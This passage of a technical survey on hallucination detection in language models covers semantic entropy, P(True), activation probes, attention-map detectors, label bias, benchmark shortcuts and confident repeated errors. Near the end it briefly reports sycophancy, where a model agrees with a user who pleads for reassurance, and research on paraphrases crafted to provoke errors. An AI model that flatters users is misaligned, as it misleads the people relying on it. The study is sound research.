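A program can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. P(True), a method Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores the answer by the probability that the model gives to the reply "True". This requires one more run of the model and access to token probabilities. If only the text is available, the program can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

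Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate version of P(True) in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The model first generated several answers to the question, then judged whether its main answer was true with all of them in the prompt. The prompt also included up to 20 examples with known results. P(True) improved with model size in their tests, so these results may understate its usefulness with stronger models. However, the same model writes and judges the answer, so an association that made a wrong answer probable may also lead the model to judge it true.

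### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy does this in four steps:

1. The program samples several answers, typically ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. It sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgment, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.
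3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and scales the totals so that they sum to one. If token probabilities are not available, it uses each group's share of the answers instead.
4. It computes the entropy of these shares, where p(c) is the share of group c:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose ten replies about the fire in the village church split into six that give 1874, three that give 1847 and one that gives 1901. Using shares of the answers, the semantic entropy is

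−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten replies gave the same year, and ln 10, or 2.30, if they gave ten different years. The program sorts the replies by meaning because all ten may use different words. Without that step, it would count ten different answers and calculate 2.30 here too.

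The standard reference for semantic entropy is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and three colleagues. Three of the four had introduced the measure in 2023. They tested it on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple math problems. They withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few errors with them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without sorting by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations.

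Semantic entropy is meant to detect random errors, which its developers call confabulations. The test counted all wrong answers, including consistent ones that it is not suited to detect, so its score of 0.790 probably understates how well it detects random ones.

A version of the method also checks paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and a program extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program measured how much these answers and the original claim differed in meaning. This detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true, though 150 claims from a single model are a small sample.

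The sorting step can cause false alarms. Asked when a British television service launched, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Newer variants avoid such sharp divisions. Kernel language entropy, for example, uses a graph of how strongly the answers imply one another. Ten samples can also miss less common answers. A meaning with a probability of 5% is absent from about 60% of sets of ten. *SENECA* (2026) proposes a better way to estimate entropy from so few samples.

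The method's main drawback is that each question requires about ten extra answers and many comparisons between them. However, the version based on shares needs only the model's text. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this whole group of methods works on closed models.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe reads the model's activations directly. The simplest kind takes the vector h at one token and computes the probability of an error as

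p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b are learned from answers that someone has labeled right or wrong. The probe needs access to the model's internals, but once trained it adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Labeling takes the most work, and *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why it may be unavoidable. Under the paper's assumptions, training a detector on correct statements alone is a problem known to be very hard in general, but adding labeled errors can make detection possible.

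Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes a long answer. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label the names and other details in the training texts. They trained a simple linear probe and a stronger version that also adds small trainable parts, called LoRA adapters, to the model. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

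| | Long factual replies | Long medical replies | Short trivia answers | Math solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes were trained on long factual replies and trivia but not on medical or math material, so their results in the medical and math columns are more impressive. However, the labels contain errors. In a check with deliberately inserted mistakes, the labeling program found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

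The stronger probe caught 72% of the invented details in long factual replies, at a threshold that flagged 10% of the genuine ones. If a set of answers contained 1,000 details, 50 of them invented, the probe would flag 36 invented details and 95 genuine ones, so nearly three out of four alarms would be false. The researchers also stopped the model whenever the probe raised an alarm during a factual quiz. Reducing errors meaningfully this way eliminated about half of the correct answers, and the researchers do not consider the method ready for practical use.

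The probes may also miss errors that connect real people or things in the wrong way. Knowledge overshadowing often produces such errors. Kim Jong Un is a real person, so a detector of invented names may not flag him when he wrongly appears in an answer about singers.

Later researchers have extended this approach. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network and reports better detection. *Features as Rewards* (2026) also uses probes during training to flag invented details and reward the model for correcting or retracting them.

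### Detectors based on attention maps

Some detectors look for signs of error in the attention weights. An early example is *Lookback Lens* (2024), which targets statements that a document in the prompt does not support. For each attention head and each new token, the program computes the average weight on the tokens of the prompt, Aₚ, and on the tokens of the reply so far, Aᵣ. The lookback ratio is

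Aₚ / (Aₚ + Aᵣ)

Suppose 60% of a head's attention goes to a prompt of 100 tokens and 40% to a reply of 20 tokens. The average attention per token is 0.006 for the prompt and 0.02 for the reply. The ratio is the prompt's average divided by the sum of the two, or 0.23. A classifier trained on 1,000 to 2,000 labeled examples learns which combinations of ratios accompany errors. As *LEMON* (2026) summarizes the idea, a token is more likely to be unsupported if the model attended mainly to its own earlier words when producing it.

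Newer spectral methods treat each attention map as a network in which the tokens are points and the weights are connections. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) describes this network with a matrix called the Laplacian and gives its largest eigenvalues to a classifier. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarize a matrix, and they are usually laborious to compute. Here they are simple, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. All entries on one side of the matrix's diagonal are therefore zero, and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries themselves:

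lᵢ = sᵢ − aᵢ

Here sᵢ measures how much attention token i receives, and aᵢ is the attention it gives to itself. With ten eigenvalues per head, a model with 1,024 heads yields 10,240 numbers for the classifier. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sᵢ measures attention sinks, so the spectral detector relies partly on how strongly attention collects on a few tokens.

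Such a detector could show that a reply drew little on the prompt, or that the model's attention followed a pattern common in wrong answers. It reveals much less about salience, meaning how strongly a particular detail influenced the answer. The lookback ratio treats the prompt as a single block, so in the car wash question, a shift of attention from "car wash" to "50 meters" would leave the ratio unchanged. The spectral method keeps only the largest values and doesn't record which tokens they belong to. An unstated condition has no token of its own in the prompt, so no attention weight can directly show that the model overlooked it.

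A detector that kept the weights for each word could help a researcher choose which details to examine. The researcher would still have to remove or change the distance to show that it caused the answer "walk".

### Faulty labels and the length of answers

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. Many researchers have assigned these labels with ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the question is which country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal". The reply "Fado is the national music of Portugal" is correct, but only one of its seven words matches. Its ROUGE score is 0.25, which is below the common threshold of 0.3, so it is marked as wrong.

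*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with labels from the language model GPT-4o mini on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. People also checked 200 of the answers. Of those ROUGE marked as wrong, 40% were actually wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better than this on ordinary answers.

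Better labels lowered many detectors' scores. On one set of questions, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral-7B fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31%, not the 45.9% given in the paper, which is relative to the lower score. The AUROC of semantic entropy changed less. Averaged over three sets of questions, it fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral-7B and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama-3.1-8B.

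Random labeling errors would pull all detectors' results toward 0.5 without favoring any detector. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that a bias shared by the labels and a detector distorts the ranking. For example, ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong, and a detector based on the probability of the whole reply gives long answers a high error score. When both wrongly flag a correct long answer, the test counts the detector's mistake as a success.

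The two papers differ on how useful length is. In *The Illusion of Progress*, variation in length across several answers reached an average AUROC of 0.751 for Llama-3.1-8B, close to the 0.773 of semantic entropy, even with labels from a language model. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among the detectors once they used such labels. One reason may be that they measured the length of a single answer. Variation in length across several answers is a rough sign that the answers differ, so it may work for the same reason as semantic entropy.

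Both papers prefer labels from a language model, but these labels also need checking against human judgments. Santilli and colleagues warn that a grader may share other biases with a detector, such as a preference for a certain writing style.

### Shortcuts in the test material

Some tests also let a detector succeed without recognizing errors. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six collections of answers. Four collections put ready-made correct and wrong answers into the prompt instead of having the model write its own. On one of these, a program that only compared the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on that collection but 0.62 when the model wrote the answers itself.

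On HaluBench, where prompts don't contain ready-made answers, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 across 12 models. A method that looks for contradictions among ten samples averaged only 0.56, which favors probes, though comparing wording alone still reached 0.77. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, both probes scored at or slightly below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but they also report 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary between samples, so the size of the failure is uncertain.

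*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues at Samsung, 2025) describes a different shortcut in RAGTruth, a dataset that combines three tasks. People had marked 86% of an older Llama model's replies as hallucinated when the task was to turn structured data into text, but only 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text reply and no others had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that relies partly on attention, scored 0.73 on the whole dataset but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 on the separate tasks, so much of its overall performance may have come from recognizing the task.

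### Poor transfer to new subjects

A detector that relies on such shortcuts should fail on new material. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on a different set of questions, the overall AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that DRIFT, after training on HaluBench, scored 0.80 on other HaluBench answers but 0.52 on RAGTruth.

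Other results are more encouraging. *HACK* (2025) reports that the performance of probes for errors on facts the model knows fell by less than 5% when the researchers changed the kind of prompt that caused the errors. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a probe combining several layers transferred better than single-layer probes across 20 pairs of training and test sets, though this doesn't show that it transferred well. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers scored within 0.05 of specialized probes on short answers, while probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below specialized probes on long answers.

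These studies test different kinds of change. A new prompt for the same kind of error is a smaller change than a move from trivia to document summaries, where "wrong" means unsupported by the document. A developer who wants to use a probe on legal questions should therefore test it on labeled legal answers first. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which helps when the subject is new.

### Which methods researchers have tested on current models

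| Method | Access needed | Extra work per answer | Models in the tests described above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | Open models up to 70 billion parameters |
| Self-evaluation | Text or token probabilities | One question, sometimes with extra samples | Open models up to 70 billion, GPT-4 |
| Semantic entropy | Text is enough | About ten answers and their comparison | Open models up to 70 billion, GPT-4 |
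| Probes | Activations and labeled answers | Very little | Open models from 4 to 72 billion |
| Attention maps | Attention weights and usually labeled answers | Processing the maps | Mostly open models up to 13 billion |

None of these tests covers a leading commercial model from 2026. The best evidence on reasoning models comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu, whose tests included two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On HaluBench, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.87 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

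Developers of closed models could run probes on their own systems, but their customers usually can't. A customer could instead feed a closed model's reply to an open model and use a probe there. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models. Probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on text written by a different model, but they did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to recognize some correct statements. This is a drawback for checking commercial models, which are probably larger than the open model used to check them.

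## Why repeated, bias-driven errors escape these detectors

If a model gives the same answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. In Wunderlich's test of the car wash question, it would be zero for the 33 models that answered "walk" every time, but 0.61 for GPT-5, which was right in seven of ten attempts. A detector with one threshold for all models could therefore flag GPT-5 and pass the 33 models that were always wrong.

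How much this limit of semantic entropy matters depends on how many errors repeat and whether other detectors catch them.

### How common repeated errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define self-consistent errors precisely in *Too Consistent to Detect*. The model first answers at a temperature of zero, which yields its most probable reply. If that reply is wrong, the researchers sample 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. The error is self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the first reply, and inconsistent otherwise.

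The researchers counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, using trivia and a set of science questions called SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 errors and a larger one makes 150, and 100 of each model's errors are self-consistent. The larger model is more accurate, but repeated sampling can't detect two thirds of its errors, compared with one third of the small model's.

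The number of self-consistent errors depends on the temperature. In the earlier table of next words, "walk" had a probability of 84.4% at T = 1 and 98.0% at T = 0.5. If each reply were one word drawn from that table, all 15 samples would be "walk" about 8% of the time at T = 1 and 73% of the time at T = 0.5. Many errors that count as self-consistent in this study would therefore vary a little between samples at the higher temperature. Larger models may also put more probability on one answer, so the trend does not by itself show that they are more biased.

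In a smaller check, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of the errors Llama-3-8B made on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, were identical in all ten samples.

### How much each detector loses

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on two sets of answers per model, each with the same number of errors and correct answers. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, and those in the other were all inconsistent. The table shows the detectors' AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

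| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is chance. These low scores are partly due to the test's design, because the researchers selected these errors for agreement among samples, and semantic entropy measures disagreement. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because the correct answers did not have to pass the same filter. For example, if every error has an entropy of zero and 20% of the correct answers vary a little, a correct answer looks more suspicious than an error in 20% of the pairs. The other 80% are ties,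 which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.40.

Probes don't measure agreement, so their results are more informative. On self-consistent errors, their AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86 when they were trained on the same set of questions and between 0.69 and 0.79 when they were trained on the other set. Even 0.79 is well above chance, so the activations contain considerable information about errors that went undetected in 15 samples, although Tan and colleagues suggest that a model's activations alone can't provide enough signal.

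The study doesn't establish what caused the errors. The researchers mention common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, and leave the question for controlled experiments to answer.

### Adding a probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues noticed that different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors, so they had a second model read the question and the first model's answer. They trained one probe on each model's activations and combined the two error scores:

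score = (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

The score s₁ comes from the model that wrote the answer, s₂ comes from the second model, and λ is the weight that worked best on a separate set of answers. If s₁ is 0.2, s₂ is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.5. The second model only has to process the text once, which takes much less computation than sampling ten new answers.

For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the second probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on trivia questions, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Across all the models, the gain was 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different sets.

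Much of the gain may come from using a second model with more knowledge. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874, and the combination scored 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best setting (λ = 1) gave no weight to the first model's probe. But smaller second models also helped. Probes on two models with 3 billion parameters scored about 0.81 alone, yet combining each with the first model's probe raised the score to 0.84 and 0.85.

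When λ is 1, the detector doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, as in the cross-model test by Obeso and colleagues.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat an error because it has learned a false fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) excluded this explanation by starting with questions the model answered correctly at a temperature of zero and in five further samples. The researchers then put the same questions into two different prompts. One opened with a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a difficult test, and contained a few spelling mistakes.

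They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the confident side of the threshold. They call these errors CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

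Instruction tuning made the errors more confident. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the errors from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a first-token probability above 50%. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability above 90%. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was at least as confident in its errors as a 9-billion-parameter one.

The confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions under both prompts. Of the trivia questions that Llama-3.1-8B got confidently wrong under at least one prompt, 27% were confidently wrong under both. The same overlap was 4% for same-sized sets chosen at random from its errors, a difference that random slips would not produce.

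The Alice and Bob prompt is the weaker evidence. In its story, Alice is the smarter of the two, and Bob only needs to pass and will try his best, so a wrong answer from Bob is a plausible continuation. The child's prompt contains no such suggestion. The percentages are shares of the errors, which were relatively rare, not of all answers.

In the final version of the paper, Simhi and colleagues add a method based on probes that handles these errors better than existing methods. Tan and colleagues also found that probes did better than methods based on the model's answers.

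A model can also fail to give an answer to which it assigns a fairly high probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the correct answer in Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47% of the instruction-tuned models' errors, the correct answer had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size. Most of these are probably not self-consistent errors. If the correct answer has a probability of 30%, ten samples at T = 1 all miss it only about 3% of the time, so semantic entropy would usually show that the samples disagree. A model that repeats an error ten times is unlikely to assign the correct answer a high probability for that prompt, though it may well give that answer to a different one.

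### Surnames that predict an answer

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested one possible cause directly by building a spurious correlation into a model's training data. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city, and linked surnames to particular values, such as a birth city. With probability ρ, a person received the value linked to their surname. Otherwise, the program picked one at random. At ρ = 0 the surname is useless as a clue to the value, and at ρ = 0.9 it is nearly always correct.

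The researchers trained small models from scratch on texts about 10,000 of these people, using 50 different wordings for each person. They then taught the models to answer questions, using 30 questions and answers for each of the first 5,000 people. For the test, they took 2,000 people from the training texts and created unknown people by changing their middle names. They asked the models for everyone's birthplace and checked whether the detectors could separate answers about known people from answers about unknown ones.

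Some detectors did well at ρ = 0, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ rose to 0.9. These were perplexity, two measures of how widely the next-token probabilities are spread, an attention-based score, and linear probes. As ρ increased, the models' answers about unknown people also followed the surname rule more often. The detectors' performance declined in the same way when the invented people were added to SmolLM2, an ordinary pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters.

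A simplified calculation shows why perplexity becomes less useful. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities, each written as one token, and the model gives a known person's city a probability of 99%, so the city's perplexity is 1.01. The table shows the most probable city for an unknown person if the model has learned the surname rule perfectly.

| Strength of the correlation, ρ | Probability of the top city | Perplexity |
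|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 1.11 |

The detector has to distinguish 1.01 from 100 at ρ = 0, but from 1.11 at ρ = 0.9, where ordinary variation between names can easily change which value is larger.

Changing only the middle name can't explain the decline, because the researchers used the same procedure at every value of ρ. It may lower the scores overall by making unknown people unusually easy to confuse with known ones. For SmolLM2, the researchers used entirely random people and still found the decline.

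A more serious limitation is that the unknown people have no true birthplace. The test counts every answer about them as a hallucination, which is right in the sense that nothing in the training data supports the answer. But if 90% of people with a given surname come from one city, that city is a good guess for the next person with that surname. The experiment therefore measures whether a detector can tell a remembered fact from a guess based on a pattern, not whether it can tell true answers from false ones. A user would still want to know that a supposed fact about someone rests only on a surname.

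The wording of a question can cause the same problem. When Wang and colleagues tied one question template to a person's profession, perplexity-based detection was nearly perfect at first but declined severely as the link became stronger.

### Refusal training with a strong correlation

Wang and colleagues also tried to teach models with roughly 100 million to 1 billion parameters to refuse questions about unknown people by adding training questions about such people with the answer "I don't know". They then measured accuracy on 5,000 known people and the refusal rate on 5,000 unknown people. Names in both groups followed the same distribution so that the models could not recognize unknown people by unusual names.

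As ρ rose, both figures fell, and larger models did no better. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from models refusing to answer about people they had learned about, yet they also answered about people they had never encountered. This may be because one set of training examples pairs a surname with a city, while the other pairs the same surname with "I don't know".

Even without a correlation, teaching a model to admit ignorance about some attributes of unknown people also did not make it admit ignorance about the others. Examples of such refusals made up 12% of the training questions, so covering more attributes left fewer examples for each.

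Refusal training may still work in commercial models, which are much larger than the experiment's models and learn from far more varied examples. For instance, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions. The experiment suggests why some wrong answers may remain after such training, but it can't show how many of them come from spurious correlations.

### The test on real questions

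Nobody can set ρ for real facts, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly a question is associated with an answer. They gave SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Each model answered ten times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. They then compared the names and terms in the question with those in the answer:

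overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

If 300 articles mention the term in the question, 200 mention the answer and 50 mention both, then 450 mention at least one of them, and the overlap is 50/450, or 0.11. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by overlap.

In one example, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct society was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one.

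When the overlap was higher, models rated their own confidence higher and their ten answers agreed more often. Detectors also became less accurate, and most did barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. These detector results come only from GPT-OSS-20B and the Qwen3 model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were available only through an interface that did not allow the full set of tests, so the researchers could measure only their stated confidence and the agreement between their answers.

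This evidence is correlational. Correct answers also tend to appear in the same articles as the subject of the question, so the rise in confidence may partly reflect a higher share of correct answers. A higher share would not directly explain the fall in AUROC, because AUROC compares correct and wrong answers within each group. But the groups may differ in topic, the subject's fame or the type of answer, any of which could affect a detector. A better test would keep the question about Adve and remove only the words "computer scientist". If the model became less confident in its wrong answer, the association would be a more likely cause.

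The Wikipedia counts may also help detect the errors, as similar counts did in the study by Ni and colleagues. Unlike the confidence score alone, the counts provide some information about whether an answer is merely one that often appears with the words in the question.

### Why generalizing leads to confident errors

Wang and colleagues explain the effect with a much simpler learner called kernel regression. It predicts a number for a new case from the known labels of training cases, usually giving similar cases the most weight. Each label is either +1 or −1. In one region of possible cases, 99% of the labels are +1, and in another, 99% are −1. In the remaining region, both labels are equally likely, so a learner can only memorize each one, as it would an arbitrary fact.

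The average label in the first region is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1), or 0.98. In the second it is −0.98, and in the coin-toss region it is 0. The detector uses the prediction's distance from zero as its measure of confidence and flags any prediction whose distance is below a threshold.

If the learner smooths over individual cases, its predictions approach these averages. Its predictions for new cases in the first two regions are then confident, but it loses the individual labels in the coin-toss region. If it responds only to nearly identical cases, it retains every label and predicts about zero for everything new. The detector then works perfectly, but the learner can't generalize.

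A large language model must both remember individual facts and generalize. The main theorem therefore covers a learner that reproduces every training label but still follows the averages for new cases. As the training data grows, the learner's confidence on new cases in the first two regions approaches 0.98. A detector with any fixed threshold below 0.98 will let these predictions through, even though the learner has never seen the cases.

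However, most of these predictions are correct. Among 1,000 new cases in the first two regions, about 990 follow the pattern and 10 do not. The exceptions are random, so no detector that receives only the case could identify them. Flagging all 1,000 would produce about 99 false alarms for every error. The theorem shows that confidence can't distinguish the exceptions, but it does not show that confident answers are usually wrong. It also doesn't cover probes or checks against outside sources, and it applies to neural networks only under simplifying assumptions, such as extremely wide layers.

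Many of the errors described earlier are easier to detect in principle because the prompt contains evidence against the wrong answer, such as the word "African" in the question about a researcher. In the surname experiment, an unknown person's name gives no clue to their birthplace beyond the surname rule, so the only remedy is to recognize that the person is unknown or to consult another source.

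Wang and colleagues' statement that existing detection methods "fundamentally fail" in the presence of spurious correlations is too strong as a general claim about detectors. It fairly describes confidence thresholds in their theorem, and is close to what they observed under the strongest correlations. But their controlled models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the probes in the study by Tan and colleagues still performed well above chance on self-consistent errors. Both results can be right, because self-consistent errors have various causes, whereas the surname experiment isolates one cause and makes it unusually strong.

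### New detectors for confident errors

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) propose a detector specifically for errors that a model repeats with confidence. They assume that a model learns a well-known fact from many different contexts, so small disturbances should have little effect on it. An error memorized from a few unusual examples should be less stable, even if the model is equally confident in it.

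The program first finds the name in the model's answer. It then computes a gradient, g, a list of numbers that describes how small changes to the parameters in the model's last layer would affect its prediction of that name. Next, it adds random noise to the vectors of the question's tokens and computes a second gradient, g′. The score is

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the first gradient, and the cosine is 1 if both gradients point in the same direction. With a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.9, the score is 0.2. If the noise turns the gradient more and the cosine drops to 0.4, the score rises to 1.2, and the answer looks more suspicious.

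To test the method, the researchers kept only questions on which five samples at T = 1 largely agreed, whether the answer was right or wrong. Across three question sets and two Llama models, the new detector's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. It beat the best competing detector by about 0.12 on SQuAD but by at most 0.03 on the other two sets. Semantic entropy stayed above 0.5, probably because the researchers filtered both correct and wrong answers for agreement.

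The detector requires access to gradients and more computation than running the model alone. It works only for answers that contain a name or similar item. It also depends partly on the model's confidence. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p, so the first factor tends to shrink as the model becomes more certain.

The method's main assumption may also be wrong for errors caused by common associations. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the method can flag rare facts, because a model may learn these from only a few examples. By the same reasoning, a surname rule learned from thousands of people should be stable and receive a low score. In cases of knowledge overshadowing, the detector might then pass the frequent wrong answer and flag the rare correct one. The researchers did not test the method on errors known to come from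 spurious correlations.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes changing the model instead, by training it on several differently worded answers to each question so that its samples vary more when it is uncertain and semantic entropy can detect the disagreement. This can help when the model gives some real probability to a second answer. But a model that favors walking to the car wash by nearly a million to one might only learn to recommend walking in ten different ways, and its semantic entropy would still be zero because all ten answers mean the same thing.

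## Checking answers with altered prompts, other models and sources

A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash in ten out of ten attempts will probably do the same on the eleventh. To learn anything new, a user has to change the question, ask a different model or look for evidence elsewhere. These checks require only the text of the replies, so they also work on commercial chatbots.

### Changing one detail at a time

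In a prompt-alteration test, the tester writes several versions of a question, each with one change, and compares the answers. Some changes shouldn't affect the right answer, such as rewording the question, reordering the options or removing an irrelevant number. Others should reverse it, such as changing the purpose of the trip. The tester predicts the effect of each change before asking, then gives the model each version in a new conversation.

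Li and colleagues' distance experiment supplies the answers for a worked example with Qwen3-32B.

| Destination | Distance | Right answer | Model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car wash | 10 m | Drive | Walk |
| Car wash | 2 km | Drive | Drive |
| Coffee shop | 10 m | Walk | Walk |

The chatbot's answer stays the same when a coffee shop replaces the car wash, although it should change, and it changes when the distance goes from 10 meters to 2 kilometers, although it should stay the same. Paired scoring on CORE-100 uses the same kind of contrast.

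A changed answer shows that a detail affects the model's output, but not which answer is right or whether the detail should matter. A tester who had forgotten that the car must be at the car wash would find all three of the model's answers sensible. The test can still help by drawing the tester's attention to the distance, because many people would notice the mistake once they asked why distance should decide how a car gets to a car wash.

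The same method can show whether a user's wishes influence the answer. *SyPS* (2026) gives an example in which the model must agree or disagree with a statement by someone who feels taken for granted. One prompt is neutral, and another adds that the user really needs reassurance about being right. If the model disagrees with the statement under the neutral prompt but repeatedly agrees under the other, the plea for reassurance has influenced it. The neutral answer may still be wrong, because the statement gives only one person's view.

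*SWAY* (2026) instead has the model make the comparison within a single reply. The prompt has it identify what the user assumes, consider the answer under the opposite assumption, reason from general knowledge, answer as if the user had assumed nothing, and then give a final answer. The paper reports that this significantly reduced sycophancy on debate questions. But the user's assumption stays in the prompt and can influence every step, a problem that separate conversations avoid.

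### How many errors rewording exposes

Paraphrasing is the easiest change to automate, because a program doesn't have to know which detail matters. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested how often paraphrasing turns a wrong answer into a right one. They gave factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, then varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings without adding hints. With ten paraphrases per question, the models correctly answered at least one version of 62 to 64% of the questions they had first missed. Adding more paraphrases made little difference.

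The researchers needed the reference answers to recognize the right replies, so this share doesn't show how many errors a user would catch. On a typical question that rewording could fix, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. A user would see several different answers, with the right one usually in the minority.

When the model was invited to say "I don't know", the share of errors where it was confidently wrong in every version of the question fell from 36% to 4%, because it expressed doubt in at least one version of most of these questions. The share that rewording could fix barely changed. The invitation therefore helps mainly where the model lacks the fact or can't retrieve it.

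Rewording a question can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which would cause a false alarm. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained small models to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but provoke errors. They tested the paraphrases only on questions that the answering model had first got right.

| Model | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
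|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5 to 9.9% | 12 to 26% |
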